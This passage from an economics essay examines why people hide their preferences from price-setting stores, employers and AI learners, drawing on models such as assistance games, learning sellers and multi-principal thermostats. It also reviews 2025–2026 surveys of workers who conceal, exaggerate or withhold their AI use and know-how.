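The store still earns $1,400 in total, while the 45 keen members save $8 each. Kuang and colleagues prove that in every strategy-proof arrangement, the store earns exactly what it would earn from its best single price, and essentially no customer pays more than that price. Depending on the arrangement, customers can gain either nothing or all of the total possible gain that remains after the store takes its single-price profit.

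They interpret the full-price group as customers who stay anonymous and the discount groups as customers who reveal something about themselves in return for a lower price. This is a more hopeful view of anonymity than the two-month coffee example, where letting customers hide for free hurt them as a group.

The result depends on how easily customers can change groups. Kuang and colleagues give an example in which equal numbers of customers value a product at 1, 2 and 3. If changing groups costs less than 1, the store earns 1.33 per customer. If it costs between 1 and 2, the store may earn up to 1.67. If it costs 2 or more, the store may earn up to 2, which would leave customers no gain from buying. Similarly, a legal right to delete one's data helps customers little if using it takes hours.

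This remedy also applies more narrowly than the others. Each customer buys only once, so he has no later price to worry about, and nobody explains how 75 shoppers would form a group with exactly the right mix. The discount also lasts only if the store chooses the lower price when both prices earn the same amount. The model shows that a discount for people who reveal something about themselves doesn't have to attract everyone else, but we don't know how often this happens with real stores and shoppers.

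### Banning personal prices or disclosing them

If a store can't credibly promise not to use purchase histories, a legal ban on personalized prices can take the place of that promise. The ban removes the reason for customers to hide their preferences, because a customer's purchase can no longer raise his own later price.

Whether a ban helps customers depends on how many of them would otherwise have protected themselves. In the two-month example, a single price hurts customers who look ahead and helps those who don't.

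Maryland and New Jersey passed laws on grocery pricing in 2026, and in August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on personalized pricing. How such rules affect hiding depends on what they cover. If a rule bars stores from using location or browsing data but lets them use purchase records, shoppers still have a reason to hide their purchases. A rule against personal surcharges may achieve little if it allows personal discounts. A store could set a list price of $20 and send $8 vouchers to people who haven't bought coffee lately, and our shopper would have the same reason to refuse as before. Customers must also believe that stores obey the rule, since people who expect to be overcharged will hide whether or not it happens.

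New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, instead requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Businesses can still charge keen customers more, so disclosure alone doesn't remove those customers' reason to hide their interest.

Disclosure may even lead more people to hide. If a notice taught all the naive customers in the two-month example to look ahead, and the store adjusted its prices accordingly, 30 percent of them would refuse a first-month price below what the product is worth to them. As a group, they would also be better off. More hiding therefore does not always mean that disclosure has failed.

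Li, Li and Wang, in *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing*, reach a different conclusion because they assume customers are already suspicious. Their customers understand how a store could use purchase histories but can't see whether a particular store does. This difficulty is realistic, given an FTC study Li and colleagues cite in which 80 percent of sampled websites that collected consumer information neither gave clear notice of it nor explicitly asked for consent.

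To illustrate their argument, suppose the coffee store has to pay to set up its records. If customers can see whether it has done so, it won't, because records lower its profit when customers look ahead. Instead, it charges 0.5 in both months and earns 0.50.

If customers can't see whether the store keeps records, it is tempted to keep them secretly. Suppose customers trust it not to, and buy whenever the price is below their value. At a first price of 0.5, everyone with a value below 0.5 refuses. With records, the store can offer these people a price of 0.25 in the second month and earn an extra 0.0625. If records cost less than that, customers have no reason to trust the store.

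A store that doesn't keep records can win customers' trust by starting with a lower price. At a first price of 0.4, only people with values below 0.4 refuse. The best price for them in the second month is 0.2, which would earn the store an extra 0.04. If records cost 0.04, the store would gain nothing by keeping them secretly, so customers can believe that it keeps none. If records are very cheap, however, the first price would have to be so low that the store prefers to keep records and accept that customers will expect it.

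| Cost of records | What the store does when customers can't see | First price | Store's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Keeps records | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 | Keeps no records, but lowers its first price | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 0.07 | Keeps no records | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With disclosure, the result is the same as in the last row, whatever the records cost. This matches Li and colleagues' general finding that transparency raises the firm's profit but lowers consumers' gains and total gains. The store benefits because it no longer has to lower its price to prove that it isn't keeping records.

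In this model, disclosure also reduces hiding. When records cost 0.01 and customers can't see whether the store has them, 30 percent of customers refuse to buy even though the price is below what the product is worth to them. With disclosure, the store gives up its records and nobody has a reason to refuse. The prediction that disclosure increases hiding assumes that customers didn't previously suspect the store kept records and that the store keeps them after disclosure. Both predictions come from models, not from observing how shoppers respond to a notice.

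The Dutch surveys suggest that shoppers are somewhere in between, worried about personal prices but mostly unaware of having paid one. A notice like New York's might confirm their suspicion without helping them act on it, because it would show that their data affected today's price but not whether buying now would raise the next one. A shopper who sees only the notice knows less than the warehouse workers did in the clicking experiment, so he may be more likely to complain or go to another store than to start hiding what he buys.

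## Does the reasoning carry over to an AI that learns what people want?

A shopper hides how much he likes coffee because the store would use that to charge him more. If revealing his tastes only ever got him more of what he likes, he would have no reason to hide them. Some AI researchers want to design machines that use what they learn about people's preferences only to satisfy them.

### An assistant with no aims of its own

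In an assistance game, a machine's payoff is the same as that of the person it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Only the person knows what he wants, so the machine has to learn it from what he says and does. As in the ratchet models, the person has a lasting private trait that his actions reveal, but here the machine never uses what it learns to make his terms worse.

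*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) states the consequence as a proposition. In its version of the game, the person first tells the machine which option he prefers in each of several pairs. The machine uses his answers to estimate how much he values each option, then acts, does nothing, or proposes an action and lets him decide. The game assumes that answering does not itself make him worse off. Under these conditions, answering honestly is always best for him.

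They argue that the machine aims to maximize the user's payoff, so he gains nothing by misleading it. Lying to a store could get him a lower price. But if he prefers dark roast and tells the assistant he prefers mild, it orders mild and he gets the wrong coffee.

Benavoli and colleagues note an exception. Their model lets people make mistakes, so someone may pick the option he likes less when two options are close. If he knows beforehand which option he will lean toward this time, his best message makes the machine think he really prefers it. They expect this to stop working when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, because he then does better to aim for good results on average, but they leave the proof to later work. I think the missing proof matters, because in the economic models hiding preferences helps people only in a lasting relationship.

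A person can also be honest with such a machine while changing what he does because it is learning from him. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it generally suboptimal for the machine just to watch a person do what is best for him at that moment. He can often do better by teaching it. For example, a shopper who needs one bag of coffee might buy three different dark roasts so that his assistant learns that he likes dark roasts in general. This is strategic revelation too, but it helps the machine, as long as the machine doesn't take his purchases at face value and conclude that he needs three bags.

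### Whom does the assistant serve?

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate their game with an employee of an online retailer who must decide whether to refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back. An assistant learns how the employee weighs these options. The employee has no reason to mislead the assistant, but the customer might, because the decision can depend on whether he is telling the truth and how often he has claimed refunds before. The honesty proposition doesn't cover the customer, because it applies only to the person whose payoff the machine pursues.

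Even that person may have reason to hide his preferences if the company running the assistant has aims of its own, if the assistant's records reach someone who sets his pay or the prices he is charged, or if the assistant also serves other people.

### When the operator wants something else

Suppose a delivery service uses an AI that asks customers how urgent each order is, from 0 to 1, and picks a delivery speed on the same scale. The service wants the speed to equal the urgency, but every customer wants it 0.1 faster. If the service took their answers at face value, they would all add 0.1. It would learn to subtract 0.1, they would add 0.2, and soon the service could learn nothing from precise answers.

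Vague answers can still work. Suppose urgency varies evenly from 0 to 1 and customers can only choose between "it can wait" and "urgent". The service delivers at a speed of 0.15 to customers who say their order can wait and 0.65 to the others. A customer with an urgency of 0.3 would like a speed of 0.4, which is halfway between those two speeds. Customers below 0.3 prefer to say that their order can wait, and those above prefer to call it urgent. The two groups have average urgencies of 0.15 and 0.65, so the service has no reason to change its speeds either.

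This reasoning goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) apply it to a user who submits data to a learner with different goals. They prove that when the two sides disagree about a single quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the user's reports can influence the learner only if the disagreement is smaller than 1/4. If our customers wanted delivery 0.25 faster on this scale than the service did, they would call everything urgent and the service would ignore them. With a disagreement of 0.05, their reports can still distinguish up to three levels of urgency. These levels resemble the efficiency bands in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the regulator learns a firm's band but not its exact cost.

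The result is more encouraging when a report covers several things at once, since a customer who exaggerates his urgency has no reason to lie about which door to use. Aryal and colleagues prove that some information can still get through, however large the disagreement, if the learner's prior expectations are symmetric in every direction. Communication can also fail, because the user can send the same report whatever the truth is, which leaves the learner no reason to act on it. Aryal and colleagues also describe a case in which the user tells the whole truth about everything except the contested quantity, but it requires that the harmless facts carry no information about that quantity. If people on expensive streets tend to have less urgent orders, an address gives information about urgency and the condition fails.

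Aryal and colleagues tested their methods on four real datasets, including loan and school admission records, with two common kinds of learner. As they varied the disagreement, strategic reports gave the simulated user a higher average payoff in all eight combinations, although the gains varied widely. But they compared these reports with a case in which the learner ignores the user, so the tests don't show whether the user would have done better or worse by being honest. The theory also assumes that each side knows what the other wants, that reports cost nothing, and that nobody can check them.

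Many apps learn from what people do, and people give something up when they do something only to send a message. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an operator that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its service. In one example, a listener wants calm music while he works but also loves a singer whose songs distract him. He can decide rationally whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long he continues.

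Suppose he listens for 30 minutes when he accepts the singer and 20 when he accepts calm music. If he accepts whatever the service offers, it will always offer the singer. To change this, he has to accept the singer less than two thirds of the time, so that offering her brings in less than 20 minutes on average. Each time he refuses, he gives up some enjoyment now. Like the tire builders, he holds back because of what the other side would do if he didn't.

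Shirali proves that this benefits only people who look far enough ahead. The rest end up with whatever keeps them listening longest. Adding a button that takes a little effort to press and gives nothing in return can greatly reduce the foresight people need, because it lets them show disapproval without refusing the music. In the model, though, the operator works out people's strategies perfectly, which a real service can only approximate.

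### When the learner is a seller

Even an entirely loyal assistant can give its user a reason to hide preferences if a store can see its records. A shopper who tells such an assistant that he would pay $20 for coffee has also told the store. In the pricing models, it makes no difference how the store found out, so he has the same reason to hide it as if he had told the store directly.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller that is a learning algorithm. In each round, it offers the same buyer one unit of a good at some price, and he accepts or refuses. The seller has to learn from his answers what the good is worth to him. The buyer knows this, and may refuse a price below his value to get a lower one later.

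Computer scientists judge such algorithms by their *regret*, the difference between what the algorithm could have earned and what it did earn. The usual definition, which *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) gives for bidders, compares the result with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This can mislead when the buyer is strategic. Suppose the coffee is worth $20 to him, and he refuses every price above $5 for 100 rounds. A seller that charged $5 throughout would earn $500 and have no regret by the usual measure, since no other fixed price would have earned more given how he behaved. Amin and colleagues instead compare the seller with one that charges the best fixed price to a truthful buyer. That seller would earn about $2,000, so the regret is about $1,500.

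An algorithm learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) summarizes the main result, which is that such learning is possible only if the buyer discounts his later gains. Because the seller's regret counts every round equally, this means the seller has to be more patient than the buyer.

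For example, suppose the seller offers the coffee at $15. If the buyer accepts, the price stays there and he gains $5 a round. If he refuses, the seller keeps asking $15 for a number of rounds, then lowers the price to $10 for good. The buyer gains nothing while he waits and $10 a round after that. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the wait must last at least seven rounds to make refusing unprofitable, because 0.9⁷ is just under one half. At 0.99, it must last at least 69 rounds.

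The seller can't tell a bluff from a refusal by someone who really finds $15 too expensive, so every sincere refusal also costs it that many rounds of sales. Suppose the seller meets five sincere refusals before it finds a price that the buyer will accept. With a wait of seven rounds, it loses 35 rounds, which is about a third of a relationship of 100 rounds but only 0.35 percent of one of 10,000. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the wait has to last for half of the whole relationship. However long the relationship is, the loss stays in proportion to it, and the average loss never disappears. (A buyer whose value is barely above $15 will refuse even if he is impatient, so the seller also has to lower its price in smaller steps than these.)

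The 2014 paper's algorithm discourages such false refusals and brings regret much closer to the theoretical minimum. But the impatience it relies on is a lot to expect of real people. Someone who values a dollar next year at 90 cents today would bluff in my example unless the seller held out for more than six and a half years, and offering prices more often wouldn't shorten that. I suspect that when sellers learn successfully from real customers, it is more because the customers are inattentive than because they are impatient, since a shopper who never thinks about next month's price behaves as if he discounted it completely.

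Amin and colleagues also point out that the problem disappears when the algorithm meets a new buyer in each round and bases its price only on what earlier buyers did. Buyers then can't affect their own prices, though their choices may still affect what others pay.

### Pretending to be somebody else

A public authority can also have different aims from the people it learns about. Suppose a city tailors cycling payments to each person, giving £0.90 a trip to those who usually drive and nothing to those who cycle anyway. A keen cyclist might then want to be taken for a driver in order to get the payment.

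If the city asked people whether they were drivers or cyclists, he could say he was a driver, cycle on all ten days, and collect £9. But suppose the city watches what people do instead, and he has to drive on eight of those days to be convincing. He then collects only £1.80. If cycling is worth £1 a day more to him than driving, he gives up £8 of enjoyment to get it, so the deception leaves him worse off. If the difference is only 10 pence a day, he gives up 80 pence and is still £1 better off.

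Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, analyze this trade-off. They criticize earlier research for assuming that the authority immediately believes whatever profile a person reports. Their authority infers the profile from his choices, which are partly random. They prove that the most he can gain in round t from imitating another profile is

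R × √((t − 1) × D/2),

where R is the difference in his expected payoff between the largest and the smallest subsidy, and D measures how easily one can tell the two profiles apart from a single choice. In the first round the authority has seen nothing yet, so he gains nothing. If imitation costs him at least C in every round, it can't pay before round

1 + (2/D) × (C/R)².

If C is half of R, this guarantee covers the first five rounds when D is 0.1 and the first 50 when D is 0.01. Araldo and colleagues conclude that an authority may benefit from being unsure who is who, because pretending then has less effect. I would be careful with this conclusion, since a person also gives up little by imitating a profile that is hard to tell from their own. For two very similar profiles, C shrinks in proportion to the difference between them and D shrinks with its square, so the two effects roughly cancel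 in the formula.

They also ran simulations based on real travel choices in London, with three profiles that leaned towards cycling, public transport and driving. The optimal cycling subsidies for these profiles were £0, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. Honest cyclists did better on average than cyclists who pretended to have a different profile. When the simulated authority accepted reported profiles at once, the cyclists who pretended did better.

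The cyclists were simulated, and they could cheat only by choosing a false profile and keeping to it in every round. A real person could drive for a month, win the larger subsidy, and then cycle until the authority noticed. Araldo and colleagues rule this out because they doubt that people make such complicated plans. But this plan is not much harder than that of the students who sealed envelopes, who held back in the first period and sped up in the second, when doing so could no longer hurt them.

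### Sharing a thermostat

People can have a reason to mislead an assistant simply because it serves more than one person, even if it has no aims of its own and does not share its records.

Anna and Ben share a flat with a thermostat that learns. Anna is most comfortable at 19 degrees and Ben at 22. The system records the temperature each chooses on an evening alone, then keeps the flat at the average for the rest of the month. If both choose what they like, it sets 20.5. But Ben comes home on his evening to find the heating at 19, and since he is going out again in an hour, he leaves it there. The system records 19 as his preference and sets 19 for the month. The flat is now 3 degrees too cold for him instead of 1.5.

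Next month, Ben won't leave the heating at 19 again, even when he doesn't mind it. He could also set 25, because the average of 19 and 25 is the 22 he wants. Anna can then set a lower temperature than she wants, to pull the average back down. If the dial runs from 15 to 25, Ben ends up at 25 and Anna at 15, and neither can gain by changing their setting. The system sets 20, having learned only that Ben likes it warmer than Anna does.

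The system isn't on anybody's side here. It tries to do what is best for the two of them together, but that isn't the same as what is best for Ben. Fickinger and colleagues call this a multi-principal assistance game. (Their "principals" are the people the machine works for, whereas in the ratchet models a principal is the party that sets the terms.)

They use Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting to show that the problem extends far beyond thermostats. They call a system *straightforward* if each person has a way of acting that is best for him whatever the others do. If people could want anything, and they care very little about what happens while the system is watching them, a deterministic system is straightforward only if it chooses between just two possible outcomes or lets a single person decide. Adding chance helps little, since a straightforward system can then only mix rules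 that are limited in much the same way.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show how a person can mislead a common type of learner, one that matches the average of everyone's behavior. He multiplies what he wants by the number of people, subtracts what the others did, and comes as close to the result as he can. For Ben, that is 2 × 22 − 19 = 25. The original paper simulated two people moving around a small grid. One of them did best by being honest when the other had similar tastes, but not when the other wanted something quite different.

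The theorem has exceptions, and the thermostat may be one of them. Each flatmate has one favorite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. If a third flatmate who likes 20 moved in, the system could use the middle of the three temperatures instead of the average. It would then choose 20, and Ben couldn't raise this by setting 25. But Fickinger and colleagues point out in the follow-up that preferences about real tasks are often more complicated.

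They prefer to rely on the fact that people have to live with what they demonstrate. If Ben sets 25, he spends the evening in a flat that is too hot. Suppose his discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 22, and his own evening counts β times as much as everything the system does afterwards. While Anna stays at 19, he does best to exaggerate by

3 / (1 + 4β) degrees.

If one evening of his determines the next 29, he should still set about 24.6 degrees. If he spends as long at his own setting as the system spends at its average, he should set 22.6. He never quite stops exaggerating, because a small deviation from his favorite temperature barely affects his comfort. Full separation was so hard for the same reason when workers' ability varied continuously.

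Fickinger and colleagues can guarantee complete honesty when small lies aren't possible. If people value outcomes in whole points from 0 to M, no lie is worthwhile when their own actions in the demonstration count more than M times as much as the machine's later actions. On a ten-point scale, the machine's later actions would have to matter less than a tenth as much as the demonstration, so the guarantee covers only machines that have little effect on people.

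Smaller consequences can still discourage lying. Suppose three flatmates each cook a dish for themselves, and a kitchen robot then makes everybody the most popular one, choosing at random if there is a tie. One flatmate values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. One of the others has cooked pasta and the other soup. If he cooks curry, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to him on average. If he cooks pasta, the robot makes pasta, which is worth 0.4. So he would pretend to prefer pasta if only the robot's meal mattered. But if he also eats what he cooks, and both meals count equally, curry gives him 0.83 and pasta 0.8. For this kind of vote, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from one third to one ninth.

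When people run a system themselves for longer, they gain less by misleading it, but they also wait longer for a setting that suits the group.

### Do people think that far ahead?

Most of these models assume that people foresee what a learner will do with their choices. But in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) expect users of most recommender systems, which choose videos, songs or products for each person, to act largely without strategy. They accept that users may plan ahead somewhat, and even try to influence what the system will show them, but think it unlikely that users reason about how the system or other users will behave. They expect more strategy from video makers, who compete for an audience. The paper sets out problems for research and does not test these expectations.

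In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue that users do adapt. A Facebook user may ignore a post that interests him because he believes that clicking on it will bring him too many similar posts. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which over half of users consciously adapted their behavior in this sort of way.

The two papers disagree less than it seems. The Facebook user needs only a rule of thumb, that clicking on something brings more of it, and Boutilier and colleagues allow for that. They doubt that people work out what the system will infer from their choices. A shopper has to do this to predict next month's price, which depends on what the store will infer about people who refused to buy. The clicking experiments with warehouse workers are consistent with this doubt. Many workers noticed a later loss when it was simple, but few did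 when they had to calculate it.

Users can distort what a learner knows even if they only follow a rule of thumb. In Cen and colleagues' model, strategic behavior can help a platform at first, because it gives hints about what users want that the platform would otherwise miss. But what the platform learns under one algorithm no longer predicts what people will do under another. If Facebook stopped reacting so strongly to single clicks, the user would start clicking on posts he used to ignore, and Facebook couldn't have predicted this from its old data. Facebook could instead look at how long he pauses over a post, but once he found out, he might change how he scrolls.

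Users in this model care where the platform's learning eventually leads, not how soon it gets there. They therefore don't behave more naturally if the platform waits longer before using the data. Amin and colleagues' impatient buyer, by contrast, has less reason to bluff if the reward comes later. Cen and colleagues also assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works, and admit that this is a strong assumption.

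People may also exaggerate their preferences to be served better. Shirali reports that users tend to play up the ways in which they differ from others. Suppose someone likes jazz and chart hits equally. His music service will play the hits anyway because most listeners like them, so he skips them for a week and plays only jazz to signal his taste for it. The service may wrongly infer that he dislikes the hits.

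## Are people already hiding from AI systems?

The jazz lover who skips chart hits is trying to influence what a machine learns about him. But most of the concealment described in surveys and news reports in 2025 and 2026 was by workers who hid from a manager or colleague that they used AI, or how much time it saved them. Reports of people withholding their knowledge from a system that would learn it are rarer, and the most detailed ones come from China.

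### Keeping quiet about AI at work

*Why Employees Aren't Transparent About Their AI Usage*, a 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, opens with a physician who had developed a very effective prompt template for an approved AI tool. He didn't share it with colleagues who were struggling with the tool, though he believed it could help them. Anicich and Brouwers surveyed 604 American employees who used AI at work every day. Nearly one in three had intentionally withheld knowledge, workflows or techniques involving AI, according to *The CCO as AI Trust Architect*, a commentary on the article from Compliance Podcast Network.

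Infobae's Spanish version of the article gives the reasons that came up in interviews. A junior consultant said her colleagues used AI too but kept quiet because they thought it made them look less capable. Anicich and Brouwers add that many organizations treat the time people save as spare capacity and fill it with more work. Company AI systems can also record an employee's prompts and methods, so that another person or a machine can use them to take over the work.

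The worry about being given more work is the ratchet effect in a new setting. Deel, a payroll company, quotes a manager whose team used to take a day to write a certain kind of document and now takes an hour. If one of his staff had discovered the faster method alone, she could have handed in eight documents a day, and he would soon have expected eight. She could also have kept handing in one and had seven hours for herself. Anicich and Brouwers advise leaders to set an explicit rule for how people may use the time they save. In the ratchet models, that rule is a commitment, and employees may doubt it for the same reasons pieceworkers doubt a promise never to cut the rate.

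Their survey fits this reading. Among the quarter of employees who trusted their organization least, 47 percent had withheld something, compared with 14 percent of the quarter who trusted it most. The gap was wider among people whose employer had approved their AI tools. Perhaps an approved tool lets the employer see more, which worries only those who distrust the employer. But distrust may not cause the hiding. Being treated badly at work could lead someone both to distrust his employer and to keep his best ideas to himself.

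Other surveys asked more people, but mostly about a simpler matter, whether they concealed using AI at all. The figures come from EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily*, EMARKETER's *AI at work*, the Compliance Podcast Network's commentary, and Cawley (2026), in *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you*:

| Who asked | Whom people hid their AI use from | Share who hid it | Reported by |
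|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Others at work | 57% | Compliance Podcast Network |
| Gusto | Supervisors | 45% | EMARKETER |
| Ivanti | Employers | 32% | EMARKETER |
| A vendor that surveyed 13,276 people | Coworkers | 36% | Cawley |
| The same vendor | Managers | 21% | Cawley |

By contrast, nearly 80 percent of respondents in Atlassian's research said they were open about using AI. Results this different probably depend a lot on how the question was worded. Ivanti, Gusto and Atlassian also sell software to employers, who are more likely to buy it after reading that their staff are hiding things from them.

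We can learn little from these surveys about how many people fear having to work faster. Cawley reports that 41 percent of the 13,276 people surveyed feared others would find out how much time AI saved them, and worried they would then have to keep up that speed. This is the most direct sign of a ratchet in any of the surveys. But the same people hid their AI use from coworkers more often than from managers, and managers usually raise the targets.

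Ivanti asked people who kept their AI use secret why they did so. The most common reason, at 36 percent, was having a "secret advantage" over their peers, Fortune (2025) reports. According to EMARKETER, 30 percent thought their bosses would give them more work, and 30 percent feared job cuts. Since 32 percent of AI users kept their use secret, each of the last two reasons applies to about one AI user in ten. *Employees Are Secretly Using AI at Work* (Guida, 2026) describes another vendor's survey, in which 45 percent didn't disclose their use. In that survey, 34 percent feared that they would seem to be cutting corners, and only 24 percent gave job security as a reason.

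That fear is reasonable. Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to judge the same email from the same imaginary colleague. Those who also saw a note disclosing that the colleague had used AI thought less of the colleague. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) describes similar findings from a peer-reviewed article. These experiments show that disclosing AI use can hurt a worker's standing, but they don't measure whether workers hide it, because they randomized only what the judges read, not what workers had to fear.

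People can also hide their AI use for opposite reasons. If the writer in the example hands in eight documents a day and lets her manager believe that she writes fast, she is trying to look more able than she is, as people do in career-concerns models. If she hands in one document a day, she is trying to look less able. A survey about secret AI use would count both cases as hiding, although she is holding back only in the second.

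To tell them apart, we would need to know what they do with the time they save. Shadow AI Watch, a small website, reports a survey by the résumé company Novorésumé in which 47 percent of AI users finished early and kept the extra hours for themselves. This resembles what Mathewson's workers did, but it is easier to explain. A tire builder who stopped at $7 gave up pay he could have earned that day. A salaried office worker usually earns nothing extra for a second document, so he might take the afternoon off even if he didn't fear a higher target.

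### Keeping know-how from a system that copies it

Workers also withhold what they know because an AI system might learn it. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reports that 35 percent of 4,000 people surveyed by the software company Adaptavist held back knowledge for fear that AI would replace them. They hid it from colleagues, but they feared the company, which might train a machine on it. Michelle also mentions a study that surveyed 348 workers in three waves and linked AI to job insecurity, and job insecurity to hiding knowledge. Asking people repeatedly helps show which came first, but trouble at a firm might lead it to buy AI and also make its staff secretive.

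In China, this kind of hiding became a subject of public debate in the spring of 2026. On March 30, Zhou Tianyi, a researcher in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, a program he had written in about four hours. It turns a colleague's chat logs, weekly reports and presentations into an AI agent that imitates how the colleague works and writes. Zhou said he wanted to preserve the knowledge a team loses when somebody leaves, according to ECNS's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026). Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports that the project had nearly 15,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, within days.

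People in the industry told ECNS that some companies now require employees to hand in their "skills", meaning written workflows that an AI agent can follow. The more carefully employees document their work, the easier they are to replace. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, thought this unfair and within days built a tool that takes a document a company has asked for and returns a version that looks complete but lacks the important knowledge. Another tool helps workers decide which skills to hand over and which to keep.

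An employee who uses such a tool is hiding his know-how from the system, and through it from his employer. His file looks like that of an employee with nothing special to teach, so in the terms of the ratchet models the two pool. He may have more at stake than a pieceworker, because an employer with a good enough copy of his know-how might no longer need him, while the tire plant still needed its workers after it cut their rate.

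It is hard to say how many employees have done this. Caixin Global, in an AI-generated digest of its reporting, says the countertool drew over 4 million views, but most people who watch a clip about a tool never use it on their employer. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes the original program as something of a meme among young workers worried about their jobs. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that some people thought the threat was overblown, and Shujing He, interviewed by PBS, sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere.

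Some workers help AI systems learn from them. A gaming media company in Shandong made an AI copy of a departing employee with his consent. The copy answers routine questions and prepares slides, though a source at the company told ECNS that it isn't as smart as he was. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task to show AI systems how they do their jobs. The companies keep broad rights to reuse the results, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which draws on reporting by the magazine Rest of World.

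These professionals may still be afraid. An architect who refuses such a task loses the fee, and the platform can ask another architect. His refusal does little to protect his profession, just as one student sealing envelopes slowly did little to protect a group's pay rate. An employee whose own files go into an AI copy of him is in a different position, because the copy will lack whatever he withholds unless a colleague can supply it.

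Employers can also collect what they need without asking anyone to write it down. Caixin Global's digest of its cover story describes a program Meta began in April 2026 that recorded employees' clicks, typing and screens to train its AI. Employees couldn't opt out, and the company was laying people off at the time. According to Caixin Global's other digest, employees protested, calling the program an "employee data extraction factory." To hide from this kind of recording, an employee would have to do the work differently, which is much harder than leaving something out of a document.

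Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has also found some resistance, though such findings could hurt its business. It conducted 66 interviews at 58 organizations that use Claude. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* reports that when managers automated a workflow from above, the experts whose help they needed sometimes resisted, and the automation ended up fragile or abandoned. Only 2 percent of the organizations said that adopting AI had led to layoffs, though 11 percent had slowed their hiring. The experts' fears may have been exaggerated, but even exaggerated fears can make people hold back.

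Resistance can include arguing openly against a project in a meeting, which isn't hiding. Anthropic also didn't interview customers who had given up on Claude. If some of them gave up because their experts wouldn't cooperate, the interviews understate the problem.

Warehouses might seem a better place to look, because the system that watches people there also measures their pace. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, interviewing 16 of them and following their online communities. The workers describe "tricks" they use against a system that tracks their labor through handheld devices and barcodes. The tricks are a way to resist being measured, and Cheon and Erickson compare them to the games that factory workers play to get through a dull shift.

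This is good evidence that people learn how a tracking system works and act on what they learn. It would be evidence of a ratchet effect only if workers made themselves look slow now to keep a later rate down, and somebody who fools a scanner to look busy is doing the opposite. Sixteen interviews are also too few to establish how common either behavior is. In the randomized trials at another company's warehouse, most workers hardly slowed down when their speed would raise their own targets.

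None of these surveys and interviews compared people whose knowledge a system would copy with similar people whose knowledge it wouldn't. They show that some workers fear being copied and say they act on that fear, but not how much more those workers would otherwise have revealed.

### Pretending to use AI more

Many workers misrepresent themselves in the other direction. In a survey by Visier, a company that sells software for analyzing workforces, 48 percent admitted that they exaggerated how much they used AI or how good they were at it some or most of the time. TechRadar's *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* adds that 45 percent felt pressure to use AI. The workers who exaggerated did so to managers and colleagues.

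This contradicts the idea that workers simply want to hide their AI use, but it fits the reasoning behind the ratchet effect, because people have a reason to exaggerate their ability when looking able gets them better terms later. If a manager promotes whoever seems most comfortable with AI, people will mention AI as often as they can. ECNS reports that companies around the world have begun to rank workers by how many AI skills they have, which would give people a reason to claim more skills than they have.

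The same person can have reasons to exaggerate how much he uses AI and to hide how much time it saves him. An employee might tell his manager that he uses AI all day, because the manager likes to hear it and may promote him for it. He might also say that checking its mistakes takes up most of the time it saves, so that his workload doesn't grow. He would have to be careful not to exaggerate his use too much, since a manager who believes that AI has tripled his speed may triple his work. We should therefore expect people to exaggerate how much they use AI more readily than how much time it saves them. A survey could check this by asking about the two separately.

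BetaNews' *Shadow AI* reports a survey in which 45 percent of workers had used AI without telling a manager and 25 percent had exaggerated their AI skills. Anywhere from none to all of those who exaggerated might also have hidden their AI use.

Some of those who exaggerate may be avoiding the tools altogether. WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, and 54 percent of workers said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. Fortune (2026) attributes this to fear of what will happen if the tools work too well. That is possible, since a system can't learn a job from someone who never uses it. But people also do a job by hand when the tool is bad at it, or when they don't want to learn a new tool. WalkMe's business is helping companies get their staff to use software, so it benefits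 if employers see low usage as a problem they can fix.

### A shopping agent that gives its owner away

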